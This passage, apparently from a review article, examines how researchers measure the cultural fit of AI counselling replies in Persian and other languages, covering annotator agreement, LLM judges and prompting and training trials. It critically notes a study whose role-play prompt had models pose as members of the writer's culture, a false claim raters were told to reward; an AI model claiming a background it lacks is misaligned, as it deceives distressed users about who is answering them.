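Jamshidi and colleagues built *TalkFa* from Wikipedia articles, translated English conversations and Persian plays. GPT-4o drafted the text, and native speakers revised it. One native speaker from outside the project then checked 300 samples, 100 for each type of label:

| Label | Same label as *TalkFa* | κ | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
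| Purpose of a line, such as a question or request (4 options) | 85% | 0.800 | 25% |
| Emotion (7 options) | 89% | 0.872 | 14% |
| Positive, neutral or negative mood (3 options) | 87% | 0.805 | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the other two figures. In each row it equals one divided by the number of options, as it would if all labels were equally common. But most lines in the full collection are labelled "no emotion". The high kappa for emotions therefore comes from a sample in which fear and disgust were apparently as common as neutral remarks, and agreement on ordinary conversations might be different.

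For the plays, the project's own two annotators reached a kappa of 0.929 on mood, compared with 0.805 for the outsider. Those two had started from labels suggested by GPT-4o, and seeing the same suggestion tends to make people agree, even when they check it separately.

None of these kappas concerns cultural fit. Only the outsider rated how culturally appropriate the Wikipedia dialogues were, so there is no agreement to calculate. The score is also uncertain, because it is 2.70 out of 3 in the study's text and 2.60 in a table. Six of the seven scores printed in both places differ.

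An example from the editing guidelines shows that native speakers can miss an unrealistic price when they adapt a conversation to their own culture. In the English conversation, a photocopy costs ten cents. The annotators changed "ten cents" to "ten tomans" to suit Iran, but ten tomans is worth far less than a cent and is a small fraction of what a photocopy costs there.

*ParsCN* reports agreement of κ = 0.71, which matches the average for the four qualities that two raters scored: relevance (0.724), effectiveness (0.692), fluency (0.655) and tone (0.770). These four qualities do not include cultural fit. The raters scored replies from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity grouped the scores into low, medium and high before calculating kappa. If one rater gives a 4 and the other a 5, this therefore counts as full agreement, while a 3.5 and a 4 count as disagreement.

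This grouping can hide differences that change a study's conclusion. The table shows how relevant each rater found replies from six sources:

| Source of the reply | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian annotators | 4.15 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.16 | 4.13 |
| Translated from an English collection | 4.16 | 3.89 |
| Claude | 4.18 | 4.09 |
| Gemini | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Qwen | 4.25 | 4.05 |

Rater A scored the human replies lowest for relevance, and Rater B scored them highest. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity report the average of the two, which puts the human replies first. Rater A's scores are so close together that their order may be due to chance, but the finding that people write more relevant replies than models depends entirely on Rater B.

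The annotators for *ParsCN* were native speakers with postgraduate backgrounds, mostly in their twenties, who had attended a two-hour workshop and passed a quiz. This training helps raters apply the same definitions, but it may also teach them to overlook reactions that untrained readers would have.

### Why agreeing on an emotion isn't agreeing on a reply

The emotion labels in *TalkFa* come from the original English conversations, and nobody assigned new ones after translation. In one conversation, a man about to jump from a height says he is very scared, and the label is "fear". Two Iranians will easily agree on that label, but they could still disagree about whether his friend should tease him, reassure him or tell him he needn't jump. Jamshidi and colleagues warn that the English labels may not capture taarof and indirectness.

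Speakers of one language can also agree with each other while disagreeing with speakers of other languages. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used models to find everyday scenes likely to evoke different emotions in different cultures. For instance, white lanterns suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive elsewhere. In each of seven languages, at least five native speakers then labelled each scene. When two more speakers per language checked a sample, agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa.

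Speakers of each language mostly agreed among themselves, even though the scenes were chosen because speakers of different languages seemed likely to read them differently. Japanese speakers labelled 326 of the 1,166 written scenes "embarrassment", while Swahili speakers gave that label to 143. High agreement within one language therefore doesn't show that speakers of other languages share the same reading. People who agree on the emotion may also disagree about how to reply to it. Two Iranian annotators may both label the woman's message "sadness", while one thinks that advising patience is kind and the other finds it insulting.

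### Fluency, scales and missing context

Raters may let one quality of a reply affect their judgement of another, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, advice in elegant Persian can seem wiser than the same advice in stiff Persian. Asking about each quality separately helps reduce this effect. When native speakers rated pairs of posts and replies for *ParsCN*, pairs translated from English scored almost as high for fluency as Persian originals (4.26 against 4.30) but lower for cultural naturalness (3.75 against 4.14). These raters evidently did not assume that fluent text was culturally natural.

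Language errors can also distract raters from cultural ones. The annotators for *JuICE* highlighted anything that seemed wrong in a model's stories, ideas and advice. The researchers later sorted these errors into thin ones, which can be checked (such as faulty grammar), and thick ones (such as a wrong connotation or missing context). Thick errors made up 69.7% of the errors that people found in English replies for the United States, but 36.1% of those in Bangla replies for Bangladesh. The researchers suggest that obvious language errors distracted the Bangladeshi annotators from subtler problems, even though every reply had already been run through grammar correction. A better test for halo effects would give raters the same advice in good and poor Persian, and good and poor advice in the same style.

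Survey researchers have often found that people in some countries choose the ends of a rating scale more readily, while people in others keep to the middle. An average of 4.5 from Bangladeshi raters and 4.0 from Iranian raters may therefore not mean that the Bangla replies fit better. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing models within one panel of raters, or by asking people to choose between replies, as Havaldar and colleagues did.

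Most raters see only one turn of a conversation. Havaldar and colleagues' conversations, like the taarof scenarios, stop after a single answer. In counselling, the best first reply to the woman may be a short question about what she meant by her last sentence. A rater who sees nothing else could mark that reply as empty. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) partly solves this by showing raters the whole conversation and asking them to score one highlighted exchange. Even then, the rater can't know how a real person would have answered.

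### Small panels and lost minorities

Small panels easily miss objections. If 30% of Iranians would find a reply offensive, three randomly chosen raters would all accept it about 34% of the time (0.7³). With ten raters, that falls to about 3%.

Researchers can lose an annotator's objection when they combine ratings. *JuICE* includes an error only if every human who checked it agreed. This rule keeps out careless complaints, but it also drops any mistake that one local reader noticed and another missed. In *NepPlural* (2026), three Nepali speakers labelled 300 comments about migration on four questions. To compare one annotator with the other two, the researchers dropped every comment on which those two disagreed. This left 195 to 208 comments for each question and excluded about a third of the material, probably the most contested part.

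Havaldar and colleagues tried to preserve variation by accepting a range of answers. They number the five styles from 1 to 5, take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the three raters' choices, and accept every style in the range

μ ± 0.674σ

after rounding the ends. For a normal distribution, this range covers the middle half. But suppose three raters choose 1, 3 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the range runs from 1.65 to 4.35 and the accepted answers are 2, 3 and 4. A model that picks style 1 is wrong, although one rater chose it. A model that picks style 2 is right, although nobody did.

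A wider range also makes it easier for a model to score well. A random guess would be right 60% of the time in this example, but only 20% if all three raters had chosen the same style. Five models averaged 64% accuracy for the United States and 49% for India. Havaldar and colleagues interpret such differences as a Western advantage, but some of the gap could arise if the Indian raters agreed more closely than the American ones. They publish no agreement statistic that would let readers check this.

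### Disagreement as information

Some researchers argue that annotators' disagreements should stay in the data, an approach called perspectivism. Aquilina and colleagues follow it because communities have different norms about showing distress and asking for help. A single "correct" label would present one community's norm as everyone's.

There is a lot of disagreement to preserve. In *Tears or Cheers?*, 6,477 of the 8,162 written items had at least one valid minority emotion label. The psychiatrists disagreed systematically, with some consistently stricter than others and gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* concludes that neither averaging nor a larger panel would resolve these disagreements. More raters would make the average more stable, but it might still describe an approach that no psychiatrist follows.

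However, some disagreements are uninformative, for example because a rater was tired or misunderstood the question. To check, researchers can ask people to rate some replies again and explain their choices. If a rater gives the same answer with a coherent reason, the disagreement is probably real. Discussion can also reveal a missed fact, which is why three Indian annotators in *Translating Across Cultures* (2024) talked until they reached a consensus. But the most senior or confident person may decide the result, so it is worth recording individual ratings before the discussion starts.

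The main objection to perspectivism is practical, since a chatbot can't send the woman every reply that some Iranian would approve of. It can answer a question of opinion by describing the range of views. *Multilingual Human Preference Learning for Cultural Awareness* (2025) gives the example of whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, where a good answer is that some do and many don't. Advice is harder to give this way, because the woman can't both confront her father tonight and wait.

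A developer who has to choose one reply doesn't have to choose the most popular one. If eight raters like a suggestion and two explain that it could lead to a beating, the warning should carry more weight than two votes out of ten. If the disagreement depends on the user's circumstances, the model can ask about them. If the raters disagree only about manner, either version will probably do. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs the individual ratings and the reasons for them.

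### When the norm causes the distress

Even with better raters, measurement can't settle whether a reply should follow a cultural norm that is part of the problem that brings a person to a counsellor. A young man may write that he can't get out of bed and that his family calls depression an excuse for laziness. Another may write that his parents will disown him if they learn he is gay. If researchers ask raters what is "appropriate in your culture", the raters could reward a reply that agrees with the family.

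One approach is to follow the norms of the client's culture. Its defenders point out that the client has to live with the family after the conversation ends, while the adviser bears none of the consequences. In Iran, where sex between men can carry the death penalty, encouraging a gay man to come out to his parents could put him in serious danger. People may also value their family or faith more than the independence a Western counsellor would recommend. Critics object that a model that follows these norms may repeat the message that is hurting the client. Agreeing that depression is laziness would also be false, and could delay treatment.

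A model could instead mention the norm without taking sides. It might say that some families see depression as weakness, then ask how his family sees it and what he thinks. This lets him disagree with his parents or defend them, and it doesn't infer his views from his language. But it can sound evasive to someone who has just asked whether something is wrong with him. Neutrality is also a poor response to an immediate threat of violence or suicide.

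The case for questioning the norm starts from the client's welfare. The American Counseling Association's code of ethics makes respecting clients' dignity and promoting their welfare a counsellor's primary responsibility. It also bars counsellors from imposing their own values, so it supports challenging a harmful belief but not deciding for the client how to live. An American code can't settle what Iranian counsellors should do, but the conflict it addresses also arises outside America.

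A reply can question a norm without being foreign to the culture. One post in *ParsCN* claims that women belong at home and can't handle public responsibilities, and the reply defends their ability to hold powerful positions. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity link such replies to movements for women's rights in Iran. A rater who treats the majority's view as the whole culture leaves out the people who dissent from it. In a separate test, though, the collection's model answers scored lower for cultural relevance (3.68 out of 5) than for relevance, effectiveness, tone or fluency. Replies may lose marks for opposing common views, but the study did not test this explanation.

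Being blunt is less risky when challenging a stranger's post online than when privately advising a gay man whose parents may control his home and money. There seems to be no trial comparing these approaches in chatbot conversations, so the choice rests mainly on argument. The strongest case is for separating what a reply affirms from what it recommends. A reply can state plainly that being gay is not an illness and that the man doesn't deserve rejection, and still help him decide whether it is safe to tell anyone. For the depressed man, it can state that depression is treatable and then help him look for a way to get treatment that his family would tolerate.

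Researchers could build this distinction into their questions by asking raters whether people around the client would accept the reply, whether acting on it would be safe, and whether they would want to receive it in the client's position. For the last question, the panel should include people who have been in that position. Recruiting gay men in Iran by name would endanger them, so researchers may have to rely on anonymous participants or on people who have left the country, though those who left may know less about what is safe there now.

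## Language models as judges of cultural fit

An LLM judge can score thousands of replies in a few hours, faster and more cheaply than a panel of clinicians and people who have been in the client's position. In the 2023 study that introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge", GPT-4's judgements of English text agreed with those of human raters more than 80% of the time, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of later work.

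Using a language model as a judge saves the most in languages with few qualified raters, but these languages usually also have little text for a model to learn from. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which model judges scored the same material in 25 languages. The replies were the correct answers, so every language should have received the same near-perfect scores, but agreement between languages was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance among more than two raters. Agreement was especially poor for low-resource languages.

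*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares language-model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The judges' scores correlated with the native speakers' for grammar (a rank correlation of 0.46) and coherence (0.33), but not significantly for the correctness of the Bashkir (0.16). For correctness, the judges ranked GPT-2 above the much newer YandexGPT-5 Lite, while native speakers ranked it below.

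### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE* is the most detailed test of cultural judging. It uses 1,050 replies of up to 400 words from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3. The replies are stories, creative ideas and practical advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Each country has 150 replies in English, and each of the three Asian countries has another 150 in its main local language.

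Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked the errors in each reply. The native speakers, 44 in all, then checked the errors that the models or their fellow annotator had proposed. The researchers divided the resulting 7,470 validated passages into thin errors, which a reader can check, and thick errors, which depend on local associations and expectations.

| | Kind of error | Example |
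|---|---|---|
| Thin | Plain language mistake | Calling soy milk *kacang kedelai*, the Indonesian for soybeans |
| Thin | Wrong fact | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer |
| Thick | Wrong tone or register | Putting "Nailed It!" on a product for Korean students |
| Thick | Clash of elements | Listing snack-making among the farming activities in a teaching garden |
| Thick | Too broad or too narrow | Using *pengajian*, Islamic study, as if it meant any religious activity |
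| Thick | Wrong connotation | Describing the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace in Indonesia |
| Thick | Missing context | Leaving Catholicism and Confucianism out of Indonesia's minority religions |

Many Indonesians associate a sudden scent of jasmine with death and spirits, so a jasmine-scented scene meant to be calm may seem eerie to them. Similarly, a story set in Bangladesh might put its character in a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall (*tong er dokan*). Bangladesh has coffee shops, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong.

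The line between thin and thick isn't sharp. Omissions from the list of religions count as thick, even though anyone could check the list against the six religions that Indonesia officially recognises. When people sorted a sample of 191 errors into the categories, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted most of the rest, so small differences between categories mean little.

### How many errors the judges found

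The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors. A model received credit if the passage it marked had an overlap of more than 0.2 with a validated one. The overlap is the number of words the two passages share, divided by the total number of words they cover. If the error is four words long and the model marks a ten-word sentence containing it, the overlap is 0.4 and the error counts as found.

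Precision is the share of a judge's marked passages that match a validated error, and recall is the share of validated errors that it finds. The best judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
= 2 × 0.4646 × 0.5535 / (0.4646 + 0.5535) = 0.505

The five highest scores were:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
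| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

More than half of the passages that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged did not match any validated error. Some may still have been real errors, because the answer key leaves out anything that the annotators missed or disagreed about. Recall is therefore more reliable than precision here, though the answer key affects it too.

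Gemini and GPT may have had an advantage because earlier versions of both helped write the answer key. A newer Gemini is likely to flag the same kinds of error as Gemini 3 Pro, and those errors were more likely to be in the key. Errors that only Claude would flag would be missing from the key, so marking them would lower Claude's precision. In every setting except the United States, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each proposed more errors than the human annotators did. The annotators also accepted the models' proposals more often than each other's. The models may have proposed more clear-cut errors, or their confident explanations may have persuaded the annotators.

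To reduce this advantage, the researchers repeated the test using only errors that people had found. No judge caught more than 48% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 also disappeared, with both scoring an F1 of about 0.25. Those scores are partly an artefact, because judges presumably lost precision when they marked valid errors that only a model had proposed. The 48% better indicates how often a judge would miss errors that native speakers notice.

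The six best judges found 36% to 72% of plain language mistakes, but only 19% to 31% of cases of missing context. Part of that difference may come from the task, since a judge has to mark a passage and missing context has no obvious location. The gap between thin and thick errors was much smaller for typical judges. Averaged over 14 models, recall was 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors, depending on the country and language. Weaker judges missed many errors of both kinds.

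In a second test, the judges only had to say whether a given sentence contained an error. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time. However, calculating from the published scores, about 82% of the sentences had no error, so a judge that approved every sentence would have done nearly as well. Of the sentences that did contain errors, Claude identified 24%.

Fact-checking worked even less well. The researchers had a model extract cultural claims from the replies and look for support on Wikipedia, which gave an F1 score of 0.20, or through Google, which gave 0.12. One reply correctly described *han* as a Korean idea of collective grief but used it for mourning at a funeral, which is far narrower than its usual meaning. The search supported the claim, but the Korean annotators marked the passage as wrong.

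*CURE* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its judge scored models' answers on several "thick" qualities, and the scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.81 with those of three trained annotators. But giving a whole answer a plausible score is easier than finding what is wrong with it. The judge and the annotators disagreed strongly on 78 of the 400 answers checked, most often over differences between subgroups or over which of two conflicting norms mattered more.

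### Bangla replies and guidance for judges

In *JuICE*, the 150 Bangla replies contained 1,734 validated errors, or 11.6 per reply, while the 150 English replies about Bangladesh contained 815, or 5.4 per reply. Both totals include errors proposed by models, but the human annotators alone also marked almost three times as many errors in Bangla. Many of these were plain language mistakes, but the published percentages imply about 620 thick errors in Bangla and 330 in English. Answering in the local language can therefore introduce new faults, even though Persian prompts helped models with taarof. The counts don't prove that the models knew less about Bangladesh when writing Bangla, because wrong tone counts as thick and readers may notice it more easily in their own language.

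The judges scored highest on the Bangla replies, with an average F1 of 0.42, and lowest on the American ones, with 0.21. The Bangla replies had more straightforward language mistakes, which judges find easily, while half of the errors in the American replies were thick, so the scores do not show that the judges understood Bangladesh better. Models developed for Korean or Southeast Asian languages did no better than the leading general models, even in those languages.

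The researchers also gave the judges definitions of the error types and worked examples. For Gemma 4 31B, this raised recall from 0.34 to 0.39 and lowered precision from 0.60 to 0.52. F1 rose by 0.01, less than the variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash found 10 to 12 percentage points more thick cultural errors with guidance, but their F1 fell slightly because they also gave more false alarms. When the examples for Gemma contained only thin errors, it found fewer errors in four of the five thick categories.

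Guidance is therefore useful if native speakers will review what the judge marks, because they can dismiss false alarms but won't see errors the judge misses. It is less useful if the judge's output is recorded as scores without that review.

### Judging with and without a written expectation

The judges in *JuICE* had to supply the norms themselves. Judging is easier if a native speaker has written down what a good reply should do. For the woman with the unwanted suitor, the expectations might be "asks what she meant by saying her heart has gone cold" and "does not assume she can afford to move out". The judge then only has to compare the reply with those expectations. If the instruction is "score this reply for cultural appropriateness", the judge needs to have learned how an Iranian family might handle a refusal and what the idiom can mean.

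This difference helps explain why results for LLM judges vary so much. GPT-4 matched human ratings on 94% of 50 taarof replies, but it had a description of the suitable reply for each scenario. GPT-5 in the PsychoLexTherapy study and Grok 4 in the Bangla study had criteria, but no description of a suitable reply written by a native speaker for each case. High agreement with human ratings when a judge has such a description is no evidence that it can judge replies without one.

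The expectation should also come from someone who knows the culture. Varadarajan and colleagues used checklists written by the judge, so any mistake about a norm could affect both the checklist and the score.

Even an expected answer written by a native speaker doesn't completely remove the problem. *VideoNorms* (2025), a test of how models interpret social norms in American and Chinese videos, uses GPT-5 to compare answers with reference evidence. Its researchers expected no cultural bias from the judge because the comparison was easy. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) give a reason to check that assumption in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 questions and listed what a correct answer had to contain. They then read each model's answer and added a penalty to the list for every error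 they saw. The judges received these lists, so they only had to confirm errors that a person had already described.

The best judge, GPT-5.4, differed from the human score by an average of 10.2 percentage points, though it was too strict about as often as it was too generous. The other four judges were too generous by 2.0 to 6.6 points on average. All five did worse on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. They had most trouble with criteria that left the native speaker's knowledge unstated, such as "Responds as a sensible aunt would", which requires the judge to work out what a sensible aunt would do. Only one person graded each answer, so some of the difference between the human and model scores may reflect that person's habits.

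Writing an expectation for every case takes up the native speakers' time that researchers hoped to save. Such expectations also favour replies the writer thought of. A list that requires mentioning the aunt would penalise a reply that sensibly suggested an older cousin. Expectations work best when several people contribute to them and when they describe what the reply should achieve, such as finding someone her father will listen to.

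### ExCAM and explained scores

A developer can't tell from a score of 3 out of 5 what to change. Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, trained models to mark each cultural error in a text, name its type, rate it as minor or major and explain what is wrong. Each minor error subtracts one point and each major error five, so a text with one of each scores −6.

To train and test these models, Leiter and colleagues adapted nine existing collections, including questions about everyday life, descriptions of etiquette and opinion surveys. They treated the original answers as correct and made faulty versions by substituting a wrong answer or having another model insert a cultural mistake. In a test with equal numbers of correct and faulty texts, the best trained model was correct about 80% of the time, compared with about 68% for Phi-4, the best openly available model without this training.

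The best version passed 87% of correct texts and caught 72% of those with a substituted wrong answer. That accuracy would produce many false alarms where errors are less common. If 200 of 1,000 texts were faulty, it would correctly flag 144 but also flag 104 of the 800 good ones.

A more basic limitation is that a model inserted the mistakes, and it can only insert errors it can identify. Native readers are most needed for the errors that models don't recognise. When three people checked 80 English examples, they all agreed in 94% of cases that the text contained a real cultural error. So the inserted errors are mostly valid, but there is little evidence that they resemble the mistakes models make unprompted. The human check also covered small numbers of German, Japanese and Chinese texts, but none in Persian.

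The idea of a cultural error is also not always suitable for counselling. For the survey questions, the answer counted as correct is the most common one in the country. In one example, an imagined Malaysian answers "not well at all" where most Malaysians chose "not too well", and the report marks this as an error. By the same rule, a reply that suited an Iranian woman with unusual views could lose points because it didn't match the majority view. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards majority opinion. Their reports are more useful for showing a native reader where to look than for producing a final score.

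### How researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* examines how often researchers test an LLM judge before relying on it. A search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges. Only 33 of these papers used LLM judges to evaluate text in several languages or in a low-resource language.

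Of these, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or established answers in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did not check it at all. Three of those eight used the judge in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. A reported check may not cover the relevant language. One judge of dialogue worked in five languages, but its developers compared it with human ratings only in English.

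Fifteen papers used judges from a single family of models, and ten of those used only GPT. Such judges may favour replies from their own family. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, one judge gave its own family's replies an extra 0.99 points.

The survey doesn't count Persian as low-resource because it uses a 2020 classification based on the amount of labelled data. Three of the 33 papers list Persian among their languages. Two of them checked the judge in only some of their languages, and the third didn't check it. The survey covers one archive up to November 2025, so practice may have improved since.

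It ends with a checklist for researchers and reviewers. The main questions are whether another measure would work just as well, whether the researchers tested the judge in every language they used it for, and whether they report the uncertainty for each language. The other questions are whether people rated at least some of the replies, who those people were, and whether the study used more than one judge.

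Researchers often use several judges to offset the weaknesses of one, but this helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, three judges agreed with each other more closely than three people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 against 0.69). The researchers treat the judges' average as a reliable substitute for human consensus. Yet individual judges agreed less with individual people than with each other, which suggests that the judges shared some tendencies that people lacked. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found all four of its judges more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. When replies were accepted if at least two judges approved them, agreement with that clinician was low, with a kappa of 0.30. Requiring all four judges to approve raised it to 0.56, about the same as the best single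 judge (0.55).

### What a counselling study would need to check

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four language-model judges with three psychiatrically trained raters on 10,000 mental-health replies. The replies were scored on seven qualities, none of which was cultural fit. The judges gave higher scores than the raters did. They were reliable on guidance and information, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance. The researchers averaged the scores for each source of replies before measuring agreement, so a judge could rank the ten sources correctly and still be wrong about many individual replies.

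A study of Persian counselling replies would need its own check of the judge, using Persian replies to the kinds of problem it covers. Native speakers and clinicians would rate a sample without seeing the judge's scores. At least three people should rate each reply, so that the study can compare how much the judge disagrees with them and how much they disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a formal method, which leaves out one person at a time and tests whether the judge agrees with the others about as well as that person does. On one set of English summaries, GPT-4o could have replaced any of the three annotators for coherence, but none of them for fluency. A judge therefore has to pass the test separately for wording, advice and safety.

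The criteria should be specific. "Does the reply assume she can leave home?" is easier to check than "Is the reply culturally sensitive?" *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to people showing signs of psychosis, suggests that earlier model judges agreed poorly with human raters partly because they used broad criteria and a ten-point scale.

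Percentage agreement isn't enough to show that a model's judgements match those of human raters, for the reasons given in the discussion of kappa. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge of harmful counselling replies agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. A study should also report whether the judge's scores are too high or too low, because researchers can't assume that they will be too high. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers language lessons in ten African languages, native speakers mostly gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did.

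The sample must also be large enough. An agreement rate of 64% on 50 replies, as in *CCBENCH*, has a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 77%. With 400 replies, the interval would be about 59% to 69%. Dangerous replies are rare, so researchers should add more of them, including ones that sound warm and natural. If a judge catches all 20 dangerous replies in a sample, it could still miss up to 14% of such replies in general. It would have to catch all of about 60 to lower that limit to 5%.

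The judge should come from a different model family than the models it scores, and researchers need to repeat the check when they change the judge or its instructions. If the judge passes for wording but fails for advice, they can use it to find stiff or ungrammatical replies and have people assess the advice.

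## Trials of ways to improve fit

Researchers have tried to make replies fit better by changing the instructions a model receives, training the model further on local material, and having it adapt existing therapy texts. They have mostly measured the results by ratings, so an apparent improvement may depend on who or what did the rating.

### Changing the instructions

Liu and colleagues compared several sets of instructions using CultureCare, their collection of Reddit posts about distress. The posts come from people of Arabic (110), Chinese (141), German (119) and Jewish (92) background. Some writers have parents who dismiss depression as a phase, and one comes from a community where a broken engagement is a major embarrassment. Most of the German posts are in German, but 131 of the Chinese posts and 81 of the Arabic ones are entirely in English. The experiment therefore provides little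 evidence about how natural a model's Arabic or Chinese sounds.

The basic instruction was to answer as a Reddit user. Liu and colleagues tried four additions to it:

- Role-play: the model answers as a Reddit user from the writer's culture.
- Guidelines: the model follows seven principles based on the CCCI-R, the questionnaire for judging counsellors. One is to see the problem in its cultural context.
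- Marked signals: the model receives a list of phrases from the post that express distress or refer to culture. People from the writer's culture had marked these phrases and labelled the cultural ones, for instance as "values" or "norms and morals".
- All three together, with the guidelines shortened to four.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5. These are its average scores for cultural awareness for three small, openly available models:

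| Instructions | Aya-Expanse 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Role-play | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Guidelines | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Marked signals | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| All three | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

The combination did best with every model, though Aya gained almost twice as much from it as Qwen did. Role-play raised cultural awareness more than either guidelines or signals did for Llama and for versions of Llama and Qwen with 70 billion parameters or more. Liu and colleagues conclude that role-play is less effective than either of the others, but that is true of Aya and the small Qwen, not of these models. With the combination, the larger models scored 4.02 and 3.83, both below the much smaller Aya.

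However, Qwen and Llama scored lower for emotional support with the combination than with guidelines alone. For the German posts, the combination left Qwen's cultural awareness score almost unchanged (2.66 to 2.67) and slightly lowered Llama's (2.67 to 2.58). The judge's scoring rules may be part of the reason. They reserve the top marks for replies that show specific knowledge of the writer's culture, but a reply to someone in Germany who writes about exhaustion or loneliness may not need to mention German culture.

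The judge may also have scored the combination too highly, because the combination's four guidelines repeat the judge's criteria almost word for word. Two people from each culture provided a more independent test. They read replies to 30 posts from each model and picked the best for emotional support and for cultural awareness. Across the 12 pairings of model and culture, the combination came first for cultural awareness eight times and marked signals alone came first four times. Role-play alone never came first on either measure. This is good evidence that the signals helped. But with Aya, raters from three of the four cultures preferred signals alone to the combination, so the rise from 3.37 to 4.16 probably overstates the improvement readers noticed.

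Liu and colleagues also compared how the raters and the judge ordered all the strategies, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For cultural awareness, τ averaged 0.6 for the Arabic posts and 0.47 for the Chinese ones. This means the judge and the raters put about 80% and 73% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed more closely on emotional support (τ of 0.8 and 0.66). They often chose the same best strategy and disagreed mainly about the weaker ones.

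The raters' instructions give "As someone from a similar cultural background" as an example of a good phrase, and the role-play prompt instructs the model to write as a member of the culture without revealing its role. A model has no cultural background, so raters who followed their instructions would have rewarded a false claim.

Two psychologists assessed 200 responses, some from models and some from Reddit users. They agreed that 80% of the models' replies, but only 28% of the Reddit comments, would not worsen the distress of the person they answered. They considered 46% of the models' replies strong examples for teaching cross-cultural therapy, and another 42% usable after minor changes. They also cautioned that models could miss clinical warning signs. The Reddit comments are an easy standard to beat, since annotators had given them an average of 2.77 out of 5 for empathy. The percentages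 also don't compare adapted replies with unadapted ones, so they can't show that the adaptation made the replies safer.

The main obstacle to using the combination in practice is the time people take to mark the signals. Annotating a post took about 10 minutes and checking it another 5 to 7, which is too slow for a live conversation. A developer could have a second model mark the signals, but Liu and colleagues tested only human marks. The marks identify a phrase without explaining it, so the improvement suggests that the models already had some relevant knowledge and that the marks helped them use it. Marking *cheshm darideh* in the message about the unwanted suitor would do little for a model with no knowledge of the insult.

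Other researchers have had some success with detailed instructions. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer and Abidi (2025) had models translate workplace e-mails from English into Japanese. They compared a plain request with prompts that named the recipient's background or explained Japanese norms, and found that the tailored prompts could improve the fit. Faria and colleagues also raised scores for cultural fit with a Bangla prompt built around psychologists' examples, as did PsychoLexTherapy with fixed reasoning steps.

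### Training small models in Korean

Training can change how a model replies without long instructions in every conversation, as DPO did for taarof. Han, So and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling*, applied this approach to counselling in Korean. Their data came from an app whose users write diary entries and receive replies drafted by AI and revised by psychiatrists or psychologists.

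Han and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,558 entries and replies from 380 users. Two of the models, A.X 4.0 Light and EXAONE 3.5, came from Korean companies, and the third was Llama 3.1. They trained the models on the full data 20 times, compared with the typical one to three. Llama sometimes inserted English words into its Korean replies, so the researchers restricted its choice of words.

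Ten psychiatrists then rated replies to 50 later diary entries on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each reply. The comparison model was GPT-4o, which the researchers had not trained for Korean counselling.

| Average rating | A.X 4.0 Light | EXAONE 3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the individual entry | 3.31 | 3.06 | 3.03 | 3.44 |
| Supportiveness | 3.39 | 3.17 | 3.23 | 3.45 |
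| Cultural appropriateness | 3.30 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.29 |
| Safety | 3.11 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.33 |

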